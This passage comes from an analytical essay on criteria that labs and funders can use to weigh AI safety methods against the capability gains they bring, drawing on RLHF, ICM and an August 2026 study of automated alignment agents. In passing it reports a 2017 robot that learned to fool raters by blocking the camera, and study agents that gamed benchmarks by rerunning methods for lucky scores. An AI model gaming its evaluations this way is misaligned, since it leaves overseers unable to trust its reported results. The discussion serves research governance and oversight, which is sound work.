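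The 46% covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so it doesn't mean that AI does almost half of OpenAI's research. Researchers presumably keep back many tasks that they expect an agent to get wrong. In September, OpenAI also calculated its success rates only from tasks whose outcome it could establish. This excludes research that is hard to judge, including much safety research.

The 46% and the figures for particular tasks don't separate safety research from capability research. Monitoring a training run, for example, could mean looking for signs of deception or for a hardware fault. The September report sorts agents' work into six phases, from deciding what to study to communicating the results, and both kinds of research go through all six. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether AI raised productivity by different amounts on safety teams and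 other teams. No company appears to have published such a comparison since.

OpenAI could answer part of the question by sorting the same tasks by team, using records it already has. Researchers could answer more of it with an experiment that gives the agents from the August study two assignments, one to make a model more honest and the other to make it better at mathematics, with the same model, computing power and 48 hours for each. A single trial would show little, because closing half of the gap in honesty isn't equivalent to closing half of the gap in mathematics. Repeating the experiment with each new generation of agents could show which kind of research was speeding up faster.

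## Criteria for labs and funders

Labs and funders have to decide about a method before anyone knows most of its effects. Researchers, grantmakers and companies have already written rules that could help, though mostly for other kinds of work.

### A worksheet for research papers

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) advise safety researchers to measure both how much each new method advances a safety goal and how much it changes results that usually correlate with general ability, such as image recognition accuracy or video game scores. They want safety research to improve safety more than ordinary capability progress would have.

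Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of anomaly detection, in which a system identifies inputs unlike its training data. More accurate image classifiers are usually better at this, so researchers can improve anomaly detection just by building a more accurate classifier. Other methods improve it with little effect on accuracy, and Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to work on those.

They suggest that more cautious researchers avoid capability externalities altogether. Those working on truthfulness would study honesty and calibration and leave accuracy to others. They are wary of training on human ratings because users prefer smarter models, so a model trained to please users at summarising or programming may simply become smarter. They would rather teach models lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge.

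This advice, applied strictly, would rule out most methods that reduce human supervision. Hendrycks and Mazeika expect some researchers to object that they need more capable systems to study long-term problems. They answer that plenty of neglected problems don't require such systems, and that the rest of the field will build them anyway. This answer is convincing for anomaly detection but less so for scalable oversight. Scalable oversight is supposed to produce better judgments on hard tasks, and anyone can use those judgments to train a stronger model.

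Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote a 15-item worksheet for researchers to fill in about their papers. Seven items need a written answer, for instance on how the work might hasten dangerous AI. The other eight are checkboxes, and a tick is usually a warning sign, although no single answer is decisive.

Label-free training does well on one item of the checklist and badly on another. It needs few people, so it avoids a tick in the box for approaches that depend strongly on expert supervision or human reliability. But it almost certainly gets a tick in the box for work that helps with any of a long list of general abilities, including helpfulness, reasoning and recursive self-improvement. No item covers whether people could still notice and correct the resulting model's mistakes, though that matters more than either of these.

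Another weakness in the completed examples is that researchers assess the possible harms of their own work. One example covers a method for finding trojans, hidden triggers that make a neural network misbehave. The possible harm listed is that reliable detection might lead armed forces to trust AI more and use it in weapons. In the last item, the researchers reply that armed forces would want AI weapons anyway and that the tool reduces other risks by more than it increases this one. They may be right, but they are judging their own objection. In the example for a theoretical paper on why AI systems might seek power, the entry for possible harms is "N/A".

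### What funders and companies already look for

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large funder of AI safety research. Its *Request for Proposals* for better capability tests began from the view that such tests were not on track to play the role people expected. It required new benchmarks for AI agents to be relevant to global catastrophes, test what agents can do, measure what they are supposed to measure, be difficult and follow good scientific practice. These five requirements would help anyone trying to measure a capability externality, but none of them limits the externalities of the research.

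Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, which closed in February 2026, was for tools that help people reason in a structured way and make better decisions. Hendrycks and Mazeika list reasoning as a general ability, so an applicant who filled in their worksheet would have had to tick a warning box for the work Coefficient Giving wanted to fund.

MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, offers a placement with Coefficient Giving's technical safety team. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, the work includes writing up possible projects by importance (how much good a project could do), neglectedness (how few other people are working on the problem) and tractability (how much progress is likely). A project can score well on all three criteria and still lead to powerful AI being developed sooner.

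Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend the same three tests to individual researchers but warn that they are a poor guide for grantmakers. If a large funder leaves a crowded problem, the problem may no longer be crowded, whereas one researcher can leave without changing much.

An applicant can't learn from any of these criteria how much added capability would be too much.

AI companies have safety frameworks, which are policies on what abilities to test for in new models and what safeguards those abilities require. The 2025 frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all covered the ability to speed up or automate AI research. But their thresholds apply to models, not to training methods. Suppose a method cuts the human labels a company needs by 90% and lets it build its first fully automated AI researcher six months sooner. The framework's tests might detect the automated researcher's abilities,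 but by then the company would have been using the method for some time.

Chan and colleagues intend their measures of AI research automation partly for these frameworks. They define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. AI agents can widen this gap by producing code and experiments faster than people can review them. Hiring more reviewers doesn't necessarily close the gap, since a company may still skip reviews to save time.

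Chan and colleagues recommend that companies start by recording which high-stakes decisions involve AI, how researchers spend their time and what agents have permission to do. Rechecking old work for errors that reviewers missed would take more effort.

These rules leave gaps that six further questions could fill. Each needs evidence that somebody outside the project can check.

### Does the method target a failure that stronger models still show?

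If a failure will disappear in the next model anyway, a method for fixing it has little lasting value. The best way to tell is to run the same test on several generations of models. Suppose models from three successive years invent legal cases in 30%, 17% and 9% of their answers. The rate is roughly halving each year, so a method that removes the failure mainly helps people who use older models. If the rates are 30%, 28% and 31%, the failure will probably remain in the next model. Checking whether test scores correlate with general capability is an easy first step, but teams should count rare, serious failures separately.

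Nobody can run this test on failures that will appear only in future models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the paper on the August 2026 study, suggests training a model to forecast them. The forecasting model would train on past generations of models, predicting each one's failures from what people knew before it existed. Until such forecasts work, a team can only argue that a failure will appear later, and reviewers should give that argument less weight than a measurement.

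### What does it do to safety and capability in the same model?

The evidence here is a comparison of two copies of one model, with and without the method, that reports capability gains as well as losses. It needs a lot of questions. If each copy answers about 60% of n questions correctly, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is roughly

1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ n)

Chen and colleagues used 300 of the 14,042 questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. By this formula, the margin is 7.8 percentage points for 300 questions and 1.1 for the whole test. If a method seems to add half a point, the true gain could plausibly be as large as 8.3 points with 300 questions, but is unlikely to be more than 1.6 with the whole test. A short test made sense while the agents were trying hundreds of methods, since each check had to finish within minutes, but the researchers could have run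 the full test on the ten winners.

Test scores also don't measure the resources a method saves. A method that replaces 100,000 human ratings without changing the model's capabilities could help a company build its next model sooner. The team should therefore report the hours of human work and the computing time the method saves.

### How soon would others have it?

A team can list similar published work with dates, show which parts of its method are already public, and ask a few outsiders when they expect someone else to find the method. It should estimate separate dates for capability and safety uses, since these can differ.

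The August study has unusually direct evidence on this. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an idea that built on a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Anyone with similar agents and the same literature would probably arrive at similar methods. The study is weaker evidence about how soon others would have built the system that ran the agents, and that system may be worth more than the methods.

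The evidence for internal coherence maximization (ICM), which trains a model on its own consistent labels, supports the same conclusion. Qiu and colleagues list other approaches that have matched training on correct labels, including debate, repeated self-labelling and a sampling technique from 2025. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports that several other groups were working at the same time on unsupervised methods that make a model's answers more certain, mostly for mathematics and code.

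### Can a person still detect and correct its errors?

Reviewers can plant faults in a model's work and count how many of them people find. Suppose people catch 32 of 40 faults in the work of a model trained with the old method, but only 18 of 40 with the new one. The company has lost almost half of its ability to notice mistakes, even if the new model makes fewer of them. Reviewers should also measure how long it takes from when somebody notices a fault until they can confirm it is gone.

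Early work on RLHF includes a small example of successful correction. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only seemed to grasp them. The researchers noticed and added thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth.

Dario Amodei, who worked on the OpenAI and DeepMind project and now runs Anthropic, told reporters that its results were limited to very simple environments (The Register, *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer*, 2017). It is much harder to know what cues human evaluators would need to judge a million lines of code.

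### Who gains from publication, and could release be partial or delayed?

An assessment of a method should cover what it costs to run, who has the models and data it needs, and whether other safety teams would use it. Researchers can publish a failure and a test for it while keeping the training recipe private, or give the code to outside evaluators before publishing it.

Delay has drawbacks too. Suppose others would find a method after four months and keep it to themselves. A 12-month delay then holds back their capability gain for only four months but outside criticism for all 12. Such criticism can be very useful. After ICM became public, other researchers showed that related methods can mistake a political slant for the truth, which anyone planning to rely on label-free training needs to know.

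### What result, stated in advance, would count against the safety claim?

Before starting, a team should write down the test it will use, the minimum improvement it requires and what it will conclude if the method falls short. For example, it could promise to call its method a capability result if the model's score for honesty under pressure rises by less than 10 points on a test that outsiders control.

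Chen and colleagues automated part of this. Each agent described its method before training, and the system froze the description and reused it word for word when the result came in, so the agent couldn't invent a new explanation afterwards. But the description also had to leave out any expected result, so there was no prediction to compare the actual result with.

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the researchers admit that their results looked too good to be true. To check that correct labels hadn't leaked into training, they copied the data into a new file without the labels and ran the paper's method, ICM, again. One of them repeated the work with different code and another model. They also compared ICM's labels with labels that had the same number of errors placed at random, and models prompted with ICM's labels did better. These were good tests of whether ICM works.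 Testing whether it makes models safer would require a different test, such as measuring whether people catch fewer of the resulting model's errors.

### Three methods compared

The RLHF column uses only what people could have known in 2017.

| Question | RLHF as of 2017 | ICM | August 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do stronger models still show the failure? | Probably, since complex goals stay hard to write as formulas, but nobody had tested this | Probably, since good human labels get scarcer as tasks get harder | Yes for the ten failures taken together, unknown for each one |
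| Effect on safety in the same model | Unknown | Higher score on one automated safety measure, effect on honesty unknown | Better on all ten hidden benchmarks |
| Effect on capability in the same model | Large, since it made tasks without a scoring formula trainable | About equal to human labels overall, with faster training | Lower instruction-following scores for all ten methods, while knowledge and mathematics scores mostly held steady or rose |
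| How soon would others have it? | Unknown, though similar methods dated from 2011 | Probably within months | Soon for the methods, unknown for the system |
| Can people detect and correct errors? | Yes in simple settings, if they keep giving feedback | Only where they have trusted labels or other oversight | Partly, since descriptions are readable but AI monitors do most of the checking |
| Who gains from publication? | Anyone training systems on goals that are hard to define | Anyone with a pre-trained model | Safety teams, and anyone who swaps in other benchmarks |
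| Would partial or delayed release have helped? | Unknown | Probably not much | Possibly, by publishing the methods without the system |
| Result stated in advance | A performance target, none known for safety | None known for safety | A fixed capability check for each method, unknown for the study as a whole |

In 2017, the capability gain from RLHF was easier to see than the safety gain. Christiano and colleagues aimed for RLHF to do nearly as well as training on the true score. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, their robots did slightly better than robots trained on that score. In a driving game, people tended to reward any progress towards overtaking another car, which taught the system more than the game's own score did. The researchers had no comparable measure of safety.

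These answers would not have justified stopping the work, which was cheap and addressed a real problem. But a reviewer could have asked for one more experiment, in which raters see the robot from a single camera angle and the researchers count how often it fools them. That might have drawn attention years earlier to RLHF's tendency to produce convincing errors.

For ICM, the best evidence that the problem persists comes from a comparison with GPT-4o, a commercial model with extensive training on human feedback. On the helpfulness task, models trained on GPT-4o's labels did about as well as those trained on crowd workers' labels, and worse than those trained on ICM's. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o's own human training data limited its performance. A funder could reasonably have supported ICM on this evidence, provided the team tested it on misleading patterns before anyone used it at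 scale. The funder should also have noted that chat training was about 2.5 times as fast with ICM's reward model as with the one trained on human labels, a capability gain that doesn't show up in the final scores.

The methods from the August study were worth publishing, since they resemble existing ones and seem to have added little capability. Whether to publish the system that found them was harder to decide. Anthropic has already released the code, but releasing a later version with stronger agents would need a new decision. The company could publish that version's methods and benchmarks, and let outside evaluators run the system without releasing it publicly.

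### What funders can do with the answers

Suppose a funder must choose between two projects. One would make models more honest, tests show it adds at most a tiny capability gain, and nobody else is working on it. The other is a cheaper way for AI to grade essays, and two companies are already building something similar. Those companies will soon produce the essay grader's benefits and side effects anyway, so both matter less to the decision. The honesty project is probably the better use of the money, even if the essay grader improves a safety score by more.

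The answers also narrow the estimates in the break-even rule. If the range is still too wide to decide, a funder can pay for a better measurement before funding the whole project.

Funders can require the advance statement before the first payment, require the final report to disclose any capability gains, and hold back the last payment until outsiders have run a hidden test. The grant should pay for the test, or small teams will avoid applying.

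A large funder also needs to look at its grants as a whole. If it rejects every project that produces any capability gain, independent researchers may stop working on scalable oversight, leaving most of that work to companies that profit from capability gains.

### What labs have to decide

A lab also has to decide whether to use a method, and it profits from the capability gain. The people who approve the method should therefore not be the people who will ship the next product.

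Labs can approve different uses of the same model separately. Suppose a team builds a judge model that is good at spotting faulty code. Using it to inspect finished models improves oversight and adds little capability. Using it as a reward in training could make the next model a much better programmer, but would also reward that model for faulty code that the judge misses. The lab could allow inspection straight away and decide about training after people have checked how often the judge is wrong.

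A lab may have good reasons to keep a method secret, but it shouldn't describe this as caution if it is using the method in its own products. Secrecy then gives the lab a commercial advantage, while its use of the method still brings more powerful AI closer. If the capability gain is dangerous enough to justify delaying publication, the lab should also delay using the method to train its own models.

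Some answers will contain trade secrets. Chan and colleagues suggest sharing sensitive measures only with a small group, such as outside auditors or key government officials, and this would work for the answers too. A lab could also close the gap in its safety framework by requiring answers to the six questions before it uses a new method in a major training run.

### Objections and adjustments

Capability tests may be too narrow. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may have harmed abilities they didn't measure. The methods could also have improved some of those abilities. As one remedy, two engineers could spend a week trying to misuse the method to make a model better at something ordinary, such as programming. If they succeed easily, product teams probably will too, whatever the standard benchmarks show.

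Teams may also learn to game the criteria. In the August study, the only cheating that worked was rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score. People can do much the same by reporting only the best of several runs. To prevent this, an outsider should run the final version once on new questions, and only that score should count.

These criteria could become a formality. Most impact statements at a major AI conference were superficial, and a proposed dual-use assessment for every alignment paper could be too. Funders should therefore start with a short screening and ask for full answers only when a method could replace human labels in ordinary training. If a funder spends an hour screening each of 200 proposals and another 15 hours on each of the 20 that need a full review, the total is 500 hours. Screening and fully reviewing all 200 would take 3,200 hours.

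A more serious worry is that cautious reviewers will block good research. Christiano expects that giving up many topics to avoid side effects would do far more harm than good. If a team's answer is worrying, reviewers should therefore first set conditions, such as a delayed release or a better test, and refuse the project only if no condition would help. Reviewers who want to refuse a project should also have to estimate how much the refusal would set back safety. If a team can't name any result that would count against its safety claim, its project may still be good, but a funder shouldn't pay for it from a safety budget.

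People tend to judge their own work generously. The team knows its method best and should supply the measurements, but someone with no stake in the project should estimate how soon others would have the method and who would gain from publication. The team can reply, and the funder should keep both the estimate and the reply. Two years later, the funder can compare them with what happened and give less weight to people whose forecasts were badly wrong. Funders and labs have their own biases, so the records should include the projects they turned down. If a company soon developed a rejected method anyway, rejecting it probably slowed capability less than the reviewers had hoped.
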